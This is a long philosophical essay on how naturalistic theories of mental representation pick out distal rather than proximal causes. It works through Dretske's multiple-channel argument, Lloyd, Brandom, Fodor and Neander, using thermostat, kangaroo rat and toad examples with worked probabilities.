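Slater asked how much regularity this requires. She imagined a retired behavioral psychologist who trains pigeons to press doorbells and releases more and more of them into the neighborhood. At some point a ring stops being a reliable sign of a person, but it is hard to say when without considering what the listener wants. Someone hoping for a visit from a cosmetics seller might still count the ring as a sign of a person even if pigeons often caused it. Slater concluded that natural signs depend on interests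 and beliefs, and so cannot be the objective basis Dretske wanted for his account of belief.

The two-sensor thermostat supports her worry. If false trips have a probability of 0.15, the cold room remains slightly more probable than either sensor's tripping, at about 0.78 against 0.77. But more than a fifth of the closings now happen in a warm room, so it is doubtful that R indicates a cold room at all. A theory that required only the cold room to be more probable than either sensor's tripping would not need to specify how probable it must be for R to indicate it.

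### What makes the argument attractive

Despite this difficulty, the argument has much in its favor. It assumes that the detection system has a function, but beyond that it needs only facts about which events can cause R. It does not require anyone to intend R to stand for snakes. Slater noticed the same ambition in Dretske's whole project, which aimed to show that the laws of nature permit error by finding actual physical systems capable of it.

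The argument also explains why some creatures represent more distant things than others do. Garson gives Dretske's example of a worm with a patch of light-sensitive cells under its skin. The worm has only one way to detect light, so we have no principled reason to say that it represents the source of the light rather than the light's effect on the cells. The kangaroo rat has more routes from the same object to the same response, and we need not suppose it has an additional power to reach out to the object. Dretske placed the change "somewhere between the single cell and man", though he thought that a clear capacity for error also required learning.

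Dretske pointed out in 1981 that a voltage can reach a voltmeter's pointer by only one route, while a person can come to a belief by many. He used this difference to separate beliefs from meter readings. In 1986 he argued that the variety of routes also helps determine what a state is about.

However, Dretske's argument depends partly on his initial assumption that the system's function is to detect F. A critic could reply that natural selection also gave the system the function of responding to the stimuli that F produces, since it detects snakes by responding to those stimuli. Having two channels shows that R is not *for* indicating S1 alone, but not that its function concerns F rather than the stimuli as a group.

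### Lloyd's version without learning

Dan Lloyd's book *Simple Minds* (1989) also makes multiple channels central to representation, but it does not require learning. On Lloyd's view, a state represents whichever eligible event is most probable given that state, even if its probability is less than 1. Aizawa (1994) describes the theory and argues against it in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*.

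Lloyd illustrated the theory with Squint, an imaginary device that sits on a flat plane and needs to move toward light. Squint has two light detectors whose fields of view overlap. They feed a component that produces a signal, r, only when both detectors fire at once, and r makes Squint move forward. This design satisfies what Lloyd called the *multiple channel condition*, that r depends on at least two events occurring together and does not occur otherwise. It also satisfies his *uptake condition*, that r can cause either behavior or another representation.

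Under the *convergence condition*, r represents a single event on which all the channels depend. If several events qualify, r represents the most probable one given r. For Squint, Lloyd said, this is a light in the region where the two detectors' fields overlap. Two lights outside that region, one in each detector's field, would also produce r, but r would then be false because it would represent a light in the overlap when there was none.

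But r always correlates with "a light in the overlap or a pair of lights outside it" at least as closely as with a light in the overlap alone, so Lloyd excluded the disjunction by requiring the content to be a *natural event*. Fertilization, gestation and giving birth are parts of one natural event, reproduction, while giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank make up only an artificial one.

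Lloyd also told a story about how such a device might have evolved. Squint's ancestors had one detector, which sometimes fired in the dark. Two independent detectors seldom misfire together, so a device that responds only when both fire makes fewer mistakes.

### Either sensor or both

Dretske's rat enters state R when *either* stimulus occurs, whereas Squint produces r only when *both* detectors fire. The difference matters because Dretske's argument depends on R sometimes occurring without S1. We can see the effect by changing the thermostat's relay while keeping the same sensors and their false trips.

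| When the relay closes | Probability that the room is cold, given R | Probability that sensor 1 has tripped, given R |
|---|---|---|
| There is one sensor and it trips | 0.988 | 1 |
| There are two sensors and either trips | 0.980 | 0.827 |
| There are two sensors and both trip | 0.9998 | 1 |

If R occurs only when both sensors trip, it is an excellent sign of a cold room, as Lloyd suggests in his story about evolution. But it is also a perfect sign that sensor 1 has tripped. Lloyd could still deny that R represents sensor 1's tripping, because sensor 2 does not depend on it, but he could no longer deny this on the grounds that R can occur without it.

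Aizawa proposed a nearer event that both channels depend on, the passage of light from the overlap region to the two detectors. Light from the region must reach the detectors before it can trigger r, and Aizawa concluded that, given r, this passage is more probable than the presence of a light in the region. As stated, this seems mistaken because, leaving aside mirrors and the like, light cannot come from the region unless there is a light in it. The passage therefore cannot be more probable than the presence of the light.

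The objection works better if the rival is simply light *reaching both detectors*, whatever its source. That also happens when two lights outside the overlap trigger r, so it may well be the more probable event. Lloyd could reply that this is two events, not one. But his test for an artificial event is largely whether we describe it with a plural noun, a conjunction or a term coined for the purpose, and it would be surprising if what Squint represents depended on how we describe the event.

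Aizawa also found that choosing the most probable event tends to give the wrong property. Suppose Squint's detectors respond to cardinals. Given r, a physical object is more likely to be present than a bird, so r should represent only a physical object. If we compare more specific candidates instead, the most probable may be a large male at close range, because those are the easiest to detect. Responding to a female cardinal would then count as an error, even if Squint caught it and gained nourishment from it. These cases concern which property r represents a thing as having, and they would be a problem even if Lloyd had shown that r concerns the distant object.

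Aizawa described an arrangement of dominoes to show that the three conditions are not enough for representation. One domino knocks over two others, which together knock over a fourth, which topples a row that starts a motor. Two channels connect the fourth domino to a single event, the fall of the first. The fourth domino's fall also affects behavior, at least if the motor moves the box that holds the dominoes. Its fall carries the information that the first domino fell, but it hardly represents that fact in the way a belief would. Dretske's theory does not count it as a representation, because nothing has given the fourth domino the function of indicating anything. Several channels may help determine what an indicator represents, but they do not make it a representation.

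### Where the chains meet

Another of Aizawa's cases bears on both Dretske's argument and Lloyd's theory. A person who hears with only one ear can describe a trumpet solo much as anyone else can. If the ear is a single channel, multiple channels seem unnecessary for representing the trumpet. We might instead count the many neurons leading from the ear as separate channels, but the causal chains through them meet at the eardrum, so the person would represent the eardrum's vibration and not the trumpet.

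Dretske's partial answer is that a state can represent a distal cause when several causal chains lead from that cause to the state. The same trumpet produces different patterns of vibration when heard from across a room and from close by, so a state that it produces at both distances does not indicate any one pattern. The sound always passes through the eardrum, but the eardrum's condition varies with the pattern. This answer works only if the different patterns produce the same internal state, which merely counting neurons would not show.

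Dretske's answer does not work for a thermostat with both sensors in one plastic case. The two causal chains from the room meet in the air inside the case, which is cold whenever the room makes the sensors trip. A cup of ice held against the case could make both sensors trip in a warm room. Moving the sensors to opposite walls rules out the air in the case as a rival candidate for what the state represents, because a patch of cold air at one wall can then trip only one sensor.

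The chains from separate walls also share whatever made the room cold, such as an open window or a cold front, so the argument needs a way to exclude these earlier causes. Dretske's earlier test of cutting a link in the chain can exclude them because it ranks the room ahead of the weather. With one strip, the test also ranked the strip ahead of the room, but with sensors on separate walls it no longer favors either sensor, because R does not carry the information that either one in particular has tripped.

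## Brandom's objection: the nearest stimulus, taken as a disjunction, fits as well

In the thermostat with sensors on opposite walls, the relay's closing (R) is a better sign that the room is cold than that either particular sensor has tripped. But R is also a sign that *at least one* sensor has tripped (D), because every causal chain from the room to the relay includes a sensor tripping.

### How well the disjunction fits

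In the example, the room is cold half the time, and each sensor trips in a cold room with probability 0.8. We can suppose that in a warm room the sensors never trip, or that each trips with probability 0.01.

| Condition | Probability given R, without false trips | Probability given R, with false trips | Probability of R given the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room is cold | 1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
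| Sensor 1 has tripped | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Sensor 1 or sensor 2 has tripped (D) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The relay is closed (R) exactly when at least one of the two sensors trips (D). As long as the sensors never trip falsely, R also guarantees that the room is cold, although one cold room in 25 trips neither sensor and leaves the relay open. With false trips, R still guarantees D but no longer guarantees a cold room.

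Unlike sensor 1 alone, D also screens off the room's temperature from R. The relay closes if and only if D holds, so once we know whether D holds, the room's temperature doesn't help us predict R.

The same objection applies to the kangaroo rat that mistakes a coiled rope for a snake. Dretske's critic can say that the rat's state R was true, because R indicates "S1 or S2" and that disjunction held.

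A state that represents D can still be false, so we cannot deny that it is a representation on the ground that its content rules out error. If the relay's contacts welded together, for example, R would occur although neither sensor had tripped. The disjunctive reading therefore allows for faults inside the relay, but not for the thermostat to be wrong about the room. Ice on one sensor would produce a correct response, as would the rope in front of the rat. We may feel sure that the rat is mistaken about the rope, but only because we already assume that R represents snakes, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

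The objection can also be made without the word "or". In a real relay, the wires from the two sensors might lead to a single coil, whose magnetic field closes the contact. The condition "current is flowing in the coil" contains no "or", but it holds exactly when D does. Dretske could say that the coil is part of the relay, so its current belongs to R rather than to R's causes. In an animal, signals from the eye and the ear may come together gradually, so it is less clear where R begins. Even a theory that rejected all disjunctive contents would therefore need a reason to reject conditions like the coil's current.

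### Brandom's two points about reliability

In the 2001 essay, Brandom makes two general points that help explain why adding a sensor achieves less than it seems to. The first is that later links in a causal chain correlate better with the response. The second concerns how we sort stimuli into types.

The example of a causal chain is a dog that salivates when a bell rings. The bell moves the air, the air moves the dog's eardrums, the eardrums cause electrical and chemical changes in the auditory nerve, and these changes lead to activity in the salivary glands. Suppose that each of these effects has its usual cause 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that the other 5 percent of the time something else causes it and the usual cause is absent. Then when the dog salivates, the probability is 0.95 that the nerve fired, about 0.90 that the eardrums moved, 0.86 that the air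 moved and 0.81 that the bell rang.

Brandom also says that nonstandard causes make the earlier stages less reliable at *eliciting* the response. This is different from making the response a less reliable sign of those stages. A bell fails to make the dog salivate when something interrupts the causal chain, such as wax in the dog's ears. But interruptions also favor the later stages, because fewer can occur between a later stage and the response.

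According to Brandom, the later stages will *always* correlate better with the response. This is too strong if correlation just means the probability of the stage given the response, since a condition that nearly always holds will have a high probability however early it comes in the causal chain. But it is true of *mutual information*, which measures how much, on average, learning whether one condition holds reduces our uncertainty about another. By the data-processing inequality, if a bell affects salivation only through a nerve, the nerve's activity shares at least as much information with salivation as the bell's ringing does.

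Brandom's other point is a version of the disjunction problem. Reliability belongs to types of event, and we can always redraw a type's boundaries. If a creature seems to mistake an echidna, a spiny mammal, for a porcupine, we can say that it has correctly identified the animal as a porcupine-or-echidna.

Combining the two points gives the objection to Dretske. The second sensor gives the room two routes to the relay, but if we treat a trip of either sensor as one type of event, D, the room affects the relay only through D. The argument about chains therefore still applies, with D as the later stage. With false trips included, R shares about 0.65 bits of information with sensor 1's tripping, 0.81 bits with the room's being cold, and almost exactly 1 bit with D. Dretske was right to rank the room above either sensor, but D ranks higher still.

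D is also less contrived than "porcupine or echidna", which someone could write only after noticing a mistake and adding its cause to the list. We can write down D knowing only which sensors feed the relay, and it covers every false trip, whatever its cause.

Brandom, who cites the 1986 paper in which Dretske noticed the disjunctive rival, does not consider the problem of error fatal to theories like Dretske's. He concludes that facts about what would cause what do not, by themselves, explain why some responses are *incorrect*, because a response reliably goes with many types of stimulus and something has to favor one of them. This fits Roche and Sober's failure to find a purely probabilistic theory that solves both the distality and disjunction problems.

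Brandom thinks biological functions are a more promising addition than commands or promises, which already have content. A heart ought to pump blood whether or not anyone intends it to. Dretske already assumed in 1986 that the rat's detection system has a function, so the disagreement is about whether anything makes it R's function to indicate F, the snake, rather than D.

### Learning new signs of the same thing

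Dretske's reply relied on animals that can learn. Slater explains that Dretske had in mind *classical conditioning*, in which an animal comes to respond to one stimulus as it does to another because the two have regularly occurred together. If a tone accompanies a bright light often enough, the tone may also come to produce an internal state that previously only the light produced.

Garson applies this to the kangaroo rat. At first, the sight of a snake, S1, and its rattle, S2, are the only stimuli that produce R, so R indicates "S1 or S2". Then the rat learns to associate a smell, S3, with snakes. R can now occur when the rat neither sees nor hears a snake, so it indicates only the longer disjunction "S1 or S2 or S3". R indicates a snake both before and after the learning.

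Dretske accepted that, at any given stage of an animal's development, R naturally means that one of a definite set of stimuli has occurred. But he denied that indicating this could be R's function, because he thought such a function requires a natural meaning that is *time-invariant*, or the same throughout development. The set of stimuli changes if the animal can keep adding to it, but R still means that there is a snake, because each new stimulus came to produce R by being a sign of snakes.

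To see the effect in the thermostat, we can connect a third sensor to the relay and ignore false trips again. All three sensors miss a cold room with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the relay closes in a cold room with probability 0.992, and the overall probability of R is 0.496. The figures are now

Pr(room is cold | R) = 0.496 / 0.496 = 1

Pr(sensor 1 or 2 has tripped | R) = 0.48 / 0.496 ≈ 0.97

Pr(sensor 1, 2 or 3 has tripped | R) = 0.496 / 0.496 = 1.

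As Dretske's reply requires, the old disjunction no longer has a probability of 1, but a new one does. If we connected a fourth sensor, the new disjunction would also fall below 1, while "The room is cold" would stay at 1 without rewording.

If the sensors sometimes trip falsely, each new sign an animal learns adds false alarms. An animal that responds to any one of its signs therefore becomes a poorer indicator of the distal cause, at least if it never learns to check one sign against another. With two sensors that each trip in a warm room with probability 0.01, the probability of a cold room given R is about 0.98. With three it is about 0.97, and with ten about 0.91. The disjunction of all the connected sensors still has probability 1 given R.

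### Can a disjunction include everything learnable?

The critic might list every stimulus that *could* come to produce R, not only those that produce it now. Learning doesn't change this list, and whenever R occurs, one of the listed stimuli has occurred. The disjunction of these stimuli therefore seems to be the kind of time-invariant proximal condition that Dretske said did not exist.

The trouble is that the condition is nearly always true. Slater quotes Dretske as saying that almost any stimulus can become a conditioned one. If so, the list contains nearly everything the rat can sense, and the rat will almost always be sensing something on it. Imagine that the two-sensor thermostat could also learn to use eight more sensors, for light, noise and so on, each of which trips half the time at random. The probability that none of the eight has tripped is 1/256, so "at least one of the ten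 has tripped" is true more than 99 percent of the time, whether or not the relay closes.

On Dretske's 1981 definition, a signal carries information only about something that would not have been certain without it. R guarantees that something learnable has occurred, but this was almost certain anyway. Indicating this seems unlikely to help a rat survive or a thermostat heat a room, so it is a poor candidate for R's function.

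A better rival is "some stimulus that now produces R has occurred". This description stays the same even though different stimuli satisfy it at different times, much as different people satisfy "the current mayor". It isn't true nearly all the time, either. In the thermostat it amounts to "a sensor now connected to the relay has tripped", which has a probability of 1 given R however many sensors we add.

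Dretske could object that this description mentions R. A state with this content would represent little more than that something had caused it in the usual way. A state that indicated only that would not benefit any creature, and a theory could reasonably refuse to count it. But the critic can describe much the same stimuli without mentioning R or snakes, which the description must also avoid. The rat then represents "S1 or S2, or a stimulus that has regularly accompanied them in this animal's past", where S1 and S2 are the sight and sound of a snake.

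This description is close to an account of how learning works. Suppose a thermostat with two sensors connects a new one to its relay if the new one usually trips when the relay is closed and rarely trips when it is open. The thermostat can detect the room's temperature only through the sensors it already has. A third sensor like the first two would trip 80 percent of the time when the relay was closed and about 3 percent of the time when it was open, because a few cold rooms trip neither of the first two. A meter that trips whenever current flows from sensor 1 or sensor 2 would trip every time the relay was closed and never when it was open. The meter is therefore the better match, although it provides no further evidence about the room.

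Snakes likewise affect what the rat learns only by affecting its senses. If an experimenter repeatedly presented the smell of lavender with a convincing rubber snake, the rat might start to jump at the smell, even if no snake had ever been present. So Dretske's appeal to learning brings back the original problem, since we must now ask whether the rat has learned a new sign of snakes or a new stimulus that accompanies S1 and S2.

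Still, there is a reason to think that R represents snakes. Outside the laboratory, the sight, sound and smell go together because one animal produces all three. A naturalist who knows that R concerns snakes can predict that the rat is more likely to learn the smell of snakes than the smell of lavender, and can explain why. A list of stimuli the rat already responds to doesn't support that prediction unless we add that the stimuli have a common source. The distal cause therefore helps to explain how the list grows. But Dretske's requirement that R's natural meaning stay the same over time does not capture this explanatory advantage.

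### Slater's objections

Slater argued that "time-invariant" could mean either of two things, and that Dretske's reply needs both. It may mean that R's natural meaning *cannot* change. In an animal that can learn, R then has no time-invariant proximal meaning, since new stimuli could always come to produce it. But it doesn't follow that R lacks a proximal function. Slater imagined a creature so sheltered that only one kind of stimulus has ever produced R, although it could have learned others. She saw no good reason to deny that R has the function of indicating that stimulus. Dretske did not think the mere possibility of squirrels ringing doorbells changed what a ring means, so the mere possibility of learning should not matter for the sheltered creature.

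Alternatively, "time-invariant" may mean that R's natural meaning *has not in fact* changed. The claim that R needs a time-invariant meaning to have a function is then more plausible, but the ability to learn is no longer enough to rule out a proximal meaning. The animal must actually have learned something. Two rats with identical brains could then differ in what R represents, if one had learned the smell of snakes and the other had grown up with no snakes to smell. It would be odd if the first rat represented snakes while the second, jumping at the same rattle for the same reason, represented only patterns of stimulation.

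In a footnote, Slater adds that slow change might give R a series of functions. R could have the function of indicating "S1 or S2" for a year and "S1 or S2 or S3" after that. Dretske needs a reason to prefer one lifelong function to several temporary ones, and the fact that only one candidate lasts is not itself a reason.

Slater also questions whether learning keeps the *distal* meaning constant. Dretske held that any stimulus to which R becomes conditioned is, by hypothesis, a natural sign of F. A creature that met this description would be what Slater calls a Perfect Learner, one that never comes to respond to a false sign. But actual animals learn to avoid harmless foods that merely taste unfamiliar. After a painful experience they attack whatever provocative object is nearby, and they keep avoiding things long after the danger has gone. Dretske set out to show that natural systems in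 our world can misrepresent, so he cannot rely on a learner that does not exist.

Even a perfect sign may not produce learning. Slater describes an experiment in which Robert Rescorla played a tone to two groups of rats. The tone never sounded without an electric shock, so by Dretske's standard it indicated a shock to both groups. But one group also received shocks without the tone, and those rats did not learn to fear it, as measured by whether it made them stop pressing a bar. Learning depended on whether shocks were *more likely* with the tone than without it. An animal can therefore fail to learn to respond to a natural sign, as well as learn to respond to something that isn't one.

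A single false sign can make R a much less reliable sign of a cold room. Suppose the relay has two sensors that never trip falsely, and we connect a third that trips with probability 0.3 regardless of the temperature. The relay now closes in a cold room with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.972 and in a warm room with probability 0.3. The probability of a cold room given R falls from 1 to 0.486 / 0.636, or about 0.76. Nearly a quarter of the closings now happen in a warm room, so it is doubtful that R still indicates a cold one.

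Slater considered the possible reply that an animal always learns accurately from its own *experience*. The animal that avoids a harmless food has correctly connected two things that went together for it. But "experience" here would have to mean how the animal represents the world, and representation is what Dretske was trying to explain.

If R already has its function, I think this objection is weaker than the one about time-invariance. An animal that has learned a false sign can then be wrong when it responds to that sign, as Dretske wanted to allow. But the function would have to come from something other than the animal's perfect record of learning, and Dretske does not say what in his 1986 reply.

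### Garson's repair

Garson thinks Dretske's reply is basically sound but badly expressed. By saying that R lacks a *time-invariant* proximal meaning, Dretske seemed to allow that R has two contents, a constant one (the snake) and a changing one (a list of stimuli), and that only the constant one matters. According to Garson, a finite list is never the content of R, even at a single moment.

His argument comes from *teleosemantics*, theories that explain content through functions fixed by selection or learning. On the version Garson uses, R represents whatever some mechanism in the animal has the function of responding to by producing R. The kangaroo rat's mechanism evolved to produce R in response to "whatever sensory stimuli the association mechanism happens to recruit", not to a particular list of stimuli, because rats in different places learn different signs. Since no mechanism found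 throughout the species has the function of responding to "S1 or S2", R does not represent "S1 or S2" in any rat.

This deals well with Slater's sheltered creature. The function belongs to a mechanism that the whole species shares, so even a rat that has learned nothing has it, and we can say what R represents before the animal learns anything. R also does not acquire a series of functions as the list grows. Imperfect learning is less of a problem too. Hearts have the function of pumping blood although some fail, and natural selection could favor a learning mechanism whose new signs were right often enough.

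Garson also claims that the repair, unlike a rule against disjunctive contents, is not an arbitrary addition to the theory. Some animals can learn new signs, and for them the finite list was never a candidate for what the state represents. He notes that Barry Loewer and Daniel Dennett in 1987, and Karen Neander in 2017, disputed details of Dretske's solution, but he considers it fairly robust.

Dretske's critics usually state the rival content as a finite list, and the repair excludes every such list. But Garson's description of the function suggests another rival, "a stimulus that the association mechanism has recruited", which is a proximal condition but not a finite list. On this version of teleosemantics, if the mechanism has the function of producing R in response to recruited stimuli, R should represent that a recruited stimulus has occurred.

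Garson could answer that the mechanism evolved because recruited stimuli usually came from snakes. That is surely part of the explanation, but so is the fact that the mechanism responded to those stimuli. Garson says of the toad that a mechanism with the function of responding to worms also has the function of responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, because natural selection favored it for doing both. By the same reasoning, the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to both snakes and recruited stimuli, so something else has to single out snakes as what it represents.

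The repair also fits awkwardly with Dretske's 1988 theory, in which learning can give a function to a state in a single animal. Suppose a rat learned to jump at the smell of snakes because jumping saved it from being bitten. The rat's own history then explains its response to that smell, whatever its species evolved to do. If such learning confers functions, the rat may have a function for each sign it has learned, and we could combine them into a finite list. Garson avoids this by considering only functions that the species shares, which is reasonable but gives up part of what made learning important to Dretske.

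### A thermostat that cannot learn

Neither Dretske's reply nor Garson's repair applies to a thermostat with two fixed sensors. The relay responds only to those two sensors unless someone rewires it, so its list of stimuli is finite and time-invariant. An insect with two inborn ways of detecting a predator, and no ability to learn a third, would be in the same position. Dretske accepted something like this conclusion in 1986, when he held that a clear capacity for error requires learning as well as several channels.

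Looking for the missing variation in the history of a species, instead of the life of an individual, would prove too much for Dretske. Stimuli may change over many generations while the distal cause remains the same. Slater reports that bacteria in the northern hemisphere steer toward magnetic north, which takes them down to water with little oxygen, and that those in the southern hemisphere have their magnets reversed. Both groups need water with little oxygen, but the useful magnetic direction differs. If variation across populations were enough, these bacteria would represent the water, even though each has only one channel. Dretske denied that such simple organisms have any clear capacity for misrepresentation.

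The history of a thermostat's design provides similar variation. A manufacturer might replace the bimetallic strips with electronic sensors, later add a third sensor by the window, and still describe the relay as detecting a cold room. The manufacturer keeps parts that help to detect a cold room and discards those that don't, so the target stays the same while the list of sensors changes. This is a good reason to say that the relay is *for* detecting a cold room, and that a closing caused by ice on one sensor is an error. But the target stays the same because the manufacturer wants to heat rooms, so the relay's content is derived. If we found the same two-sensor device with no designer and no history of selection or learning, its wiring and reliability would give us no reason to prefer "the room is cold" to "sensor 1 or sensor 2 has tripped".

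## Choosing the distal cause by dependence, constancy or naturalness

The stimuli nearest to an internal state, taken as a disjunction, correlate with that state at least as reliably as the distal cause does. But the stimuli and the distal cause may differ in some other way that a theory of content could use to select the distal cause. Perhaps the stimuli produce the state only because the distal cause does, or an animal's senses evolved to respond to the stimuli as a means of responding to the distal cause, or the distal cause is one natural condition while the stimuli are only a list. Philosophers have developed each of these ideas in detail, and the thermostat is a hard test for all of them.

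### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Jerry Fodor proposed in 1987 that some of a state's causes are more fundamental than others. Suppose that dogs cause a certain brain state, X, and that foxes seen in poor light sometimes cause it too. Foxes cause X only because they look like dogs, so if dogs did not cause X, foxes would not either. If foxes stopped causing X, though, dogs would still cause it. This one-way relation is *asymmetric dependence*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory, X means "dog" if three conditions hold:

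1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. If anything else causes X, its doing so depends on dogs' causing X, and not the reverse.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's, in which a dog that salivates at food learns to salivate at a bell. The bell makes the dog salivate only because food already did, but salivating is not a thought about food.

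On this theory, X means "dog" rather than "dog or fox" because the law that dogs cause X is the fundamental one. Foxes cause X only because dogs do, so if dogs stopped causing X, the law that dogs or foxes cause it would fail too. But the law about dogs or foxes could fail while dogs alone went on causing X.

Ice on a thermostat's strip can close the contact whether or not cold rooms do, unlike foxes, which trigger the "dog" symbol only because dogs do. If we wrap the thermostat in insulation and leave a hole just large enough for an ice cube, cold rooms no longer close the contact, but ice still does. The strip is an even stronger alternative to the room as the thing the contact represents. If we clamp the strip so that cold cannot bend it, cold rooms stop closing the contact, but a cold strip still closes it however well we insulate the case. The room's link to the contact depends on the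 strip's link, and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the contact represents the strip.

The ice does depend on the room historically, but the third condition rules out dependence of this kind. If cold rooms had never closed contacts, nobody would have installed thermostats, and there would be no strip to put ice on.

Fodor discussed the problem of proximal stimuli in 1990. The encyclopedia explains it by first supposing, unrealistically, that dogs can cause X only by producing one visual pattern. If dogs came to look different, the pattern would still cause X but dogs would not, so X means the pattern. In reality, dogs produce many patterns of sight and sound. Dogs would still cause X if any one pattern lost its effect, and each pattern would still cause X if dogs came to look and sound different. There is then no single link on which all the others depend, so the theory seems to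 give X no content.

The thermostat with sensors on opposite walls behaves the same way. If we disconnect sensor 1, a cold room still closes the relay through sensor 2. If we shield both sensors from the room's air, either one still closes the relay when it trips. The link from the disjunctive stimulus D, "at least one sensor has tripped", to the relay is the best candidate for a fundamental link. If D could not close the relay, no other candidate cause could, and D can still close it when the sensors are shielded from the room.

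A defender of Fodor could deny that conditions like D ever appear in laws, especially if the list of stimuli is endless. The relay would then represent nothing instead of D. It still would not represent the room, because Fodor's second condition requires the sensors' power to close the relay to depend on the room's power to do so, and it does not.

Other objections concern the second condition more generally. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a well-placed electrode could presumably trigger X whether or not dogs could, just as a screwdriver across a thermostat's contacts would light the furnace at any temperature. Several critics have also asked why foxes can cause X only because dogs can. The natural answer, that people mistake foxes for dogs, assumes that X means "dog".

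### Statistical theories of information

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, examined a group of theories that use probabilities without Dretske's demand that any of them equal 1. Marius Usher's version is the simplest to state. A state R represents a condition S if and only if

Pr(R | S) > Pr(R | S′) for every other condition S′, and

Pr(S | R) > Pr(S | R′) for every other internal state R′.

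The first line compares the causes of one state, and the second compares the states that one cause can produce. The second line prevents a state that responds to all mammals from representing dogs, even if dogs trigger it more often than other mammals do, because a state more specific to dogs is better evidence of a dog. Chris Eliasmith also uses probabilities in both directions and adds that S and R must be causally linked. Robert Rupert's 1999 theory uses only the first line and applies it only to natural kinds, roughly the categories that figure in successful sciences.

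In the two-sensor thermostat, a trip of either sensor always closes the relay, but a cold room sometimes fails to. Even a single sensor's tripping therefore does better than the room's being cold on Usher's first condition. The room came out ahead in Dretske's argument only because that argument used the probability of the cause given a closed relay, rather than the probability of a closed relay given the cause. No candidate wins outright on Usher's test, however, because sensor 1's tripping, sensor 2's tripping and D all tie.

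Artiga and Sebastián call this the *wrong distality attribution problem*. They object that the theories pick out a cause at the wrong distance, rather than leaving the choice open. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Its activity will normally depend more closely on activity in the thalamus, an earlier stage of visual processing, than on faces, so the theories would imply that it represents the thalamus.

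Eliasmith tried to exclude such causes by ruling out anything that the system's own computations connect to the state. Artiga and Sebastián reply that many people define computations as operations on representations, so we would need to know what represents what before applying the rule. The rule also leaves light outside the body as a candidate, and it wrongly denies that some brain states represent other states of the brain or body. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds has a similar difficulty. If photons and neural states are natural kinds, they remain candidates. If they are not, no state could represent them, although people do think about photons.

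Probabilities also cause trouble when a mistake is common. Suppose that a predator avoids honeybees, that harmless droneflies mimic them, and that each insect triggers the predator's avoidance state with probability 0.6. If 40 percent of the insects are bees and the rest are flies, a bee is present on only 40 percent of the occasions when the state occurs. Usher's first condition compares how reliably each insect triggers the state. Bees and flies tie, so the state does not represent bees, but it is hard to explain why the predator avoids these insects unless the state represents bees. Artiga and Sebastián object that, on Usher's theory, we could change what a state represents by "simply killing some bees". This objection does not apply to his first condition, which ignores how many of each insect there are. The theory would still imply, implausibly, that the state represents droneflies if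 their appearance came to trigger it slightly more reliably than the appearance of bees does.

Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding functions, so that a state could correlate best with a nearby cause and still have the function of representing a distant one. They note that it would then be unclear what the correlations contributed. Karen Neander's theory partly avoids this problem because the function it uses is itself a function of responding to a cause.

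### Neander's rule

Neander holds that a sensory state represents whatever the system producing it evolved to respond to by producing that state. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something, and the cause must have this effect because of the relevant property. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, illustrates this with the toad's T5(2) cells. A small, elongated piece of cardboard moving along its longest axis activates the cells, while food without those features does not. Worms therefore activate the cells because of their shape and motion, so these are the properties the cells represent.

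This settles a question about which property the toad represents, but not whether it represents the object or the light. Neander accepts that the toad's visual system has the function of responding to both, because it evolved to respond to worms by responding to the patterns they produce on the retina.

Neander chooses between the retinal pattern and the worm with a rule about information. As Garson reports it, if Q carries information about C, but C does not carry information about Q, then C is the better candidate for the content. She defines information causally, so that an effect carries information about its cause. The pattern therefore carries information about the worm, and not the other way around. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a fuller version, in which selection favored responding to the pattern because that was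 a means of responding to the worm, and not the reverse.

To apply the rule to a thermostat, we have to let manufacturers' choices stand in for natural selection. Manufacturers kept strips that responded to their own temperature because this was a means of responding to the room's temperature. The closed contact therefore represents the room's temperature, and it is in error when ice causes it to close. Unlike Dretske's argument from several channels, the rule gives this result even for a thermostat with only one strip. It also excludes D without banning disjunctions, since responding to "sensor 1 or sensor 2 has tripped" is another means of responding to the room.

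The two versions of the rule differ on causes beyond the room. If an open window has cooled the room, the cold room carries information about the window, as an effect does about its cause. On the informational version, the thermostat therefore seems to represent the window. On the version about means and ends, it can represent the room instead, because nobody selected thermostats for detecting windows.

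For an animal, however, we have to say what makes one response the means and the other the end. The obvious answer is that worms, not retinal patterns, fed the toad's ancestors. This answer depends on what the toads gained by responding, as well as what they responded to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga have questioned whether the rule fits the rest of Neander's theory.

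### Insects that turn red

Peter Schulte thought the rule was consistent with Neander's theory but argued that it can assign the wrong content. In *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018), he wanted a theory on which perception represents external objects and their properties, not light waves or retinal images. He thought that even Neander's theory, arguably the most sophisticated of its kind, had not achieved this.

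Garson describes Schulte's counterexample to Neander's rule, in which hypothetical insects turn red whenever they eat potassium, and toads snap only at the red ones because toads need potassium. The toad's visual system responds to red as a means of responding to potassium, so by Neander's rule the toad's state represents potassium-rich food. But Neander holds that visual states represent surface properties, such as color and shape, not hidden ones.

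Ordinary worms did not raise this difficulty because being nutritious does not make a worm long and thin, so the toad's visual system did not respond to nutrition in Neander's causal sense. Potassium does make the imaginary insect red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Schulte sees the same problem in some real cases, such as smell. For example, if ripe fruit gives off a scent, an animal's nose may respond to the fruit by responding to the scent, and under the rule the olfactory state would then represent fruit.

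Neander could accept that senses sometimes represent hidden properties. This result is not absurd for some simple devices. Suppose a warehouse owner installs a thermostat in the cold store because workers keep leaving the door open, and it sounds an alarm when the air warms. Under the rule, the alarm represents an open door. If the refrigeration fails while the door is shut, the alarm is therefore wrong, but someone who thinks it represents warm air will say it is correct.

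Garson denies that the potassium case concerns distality and says that, like the dispute over worms and snacks, it concerns which property the toad represents a thing as having. This seems right about the insect. But the air in the cold store and its door are different things, so some cases do concern distance, and in those a rule that favors earlier causes still needs a stopping point.

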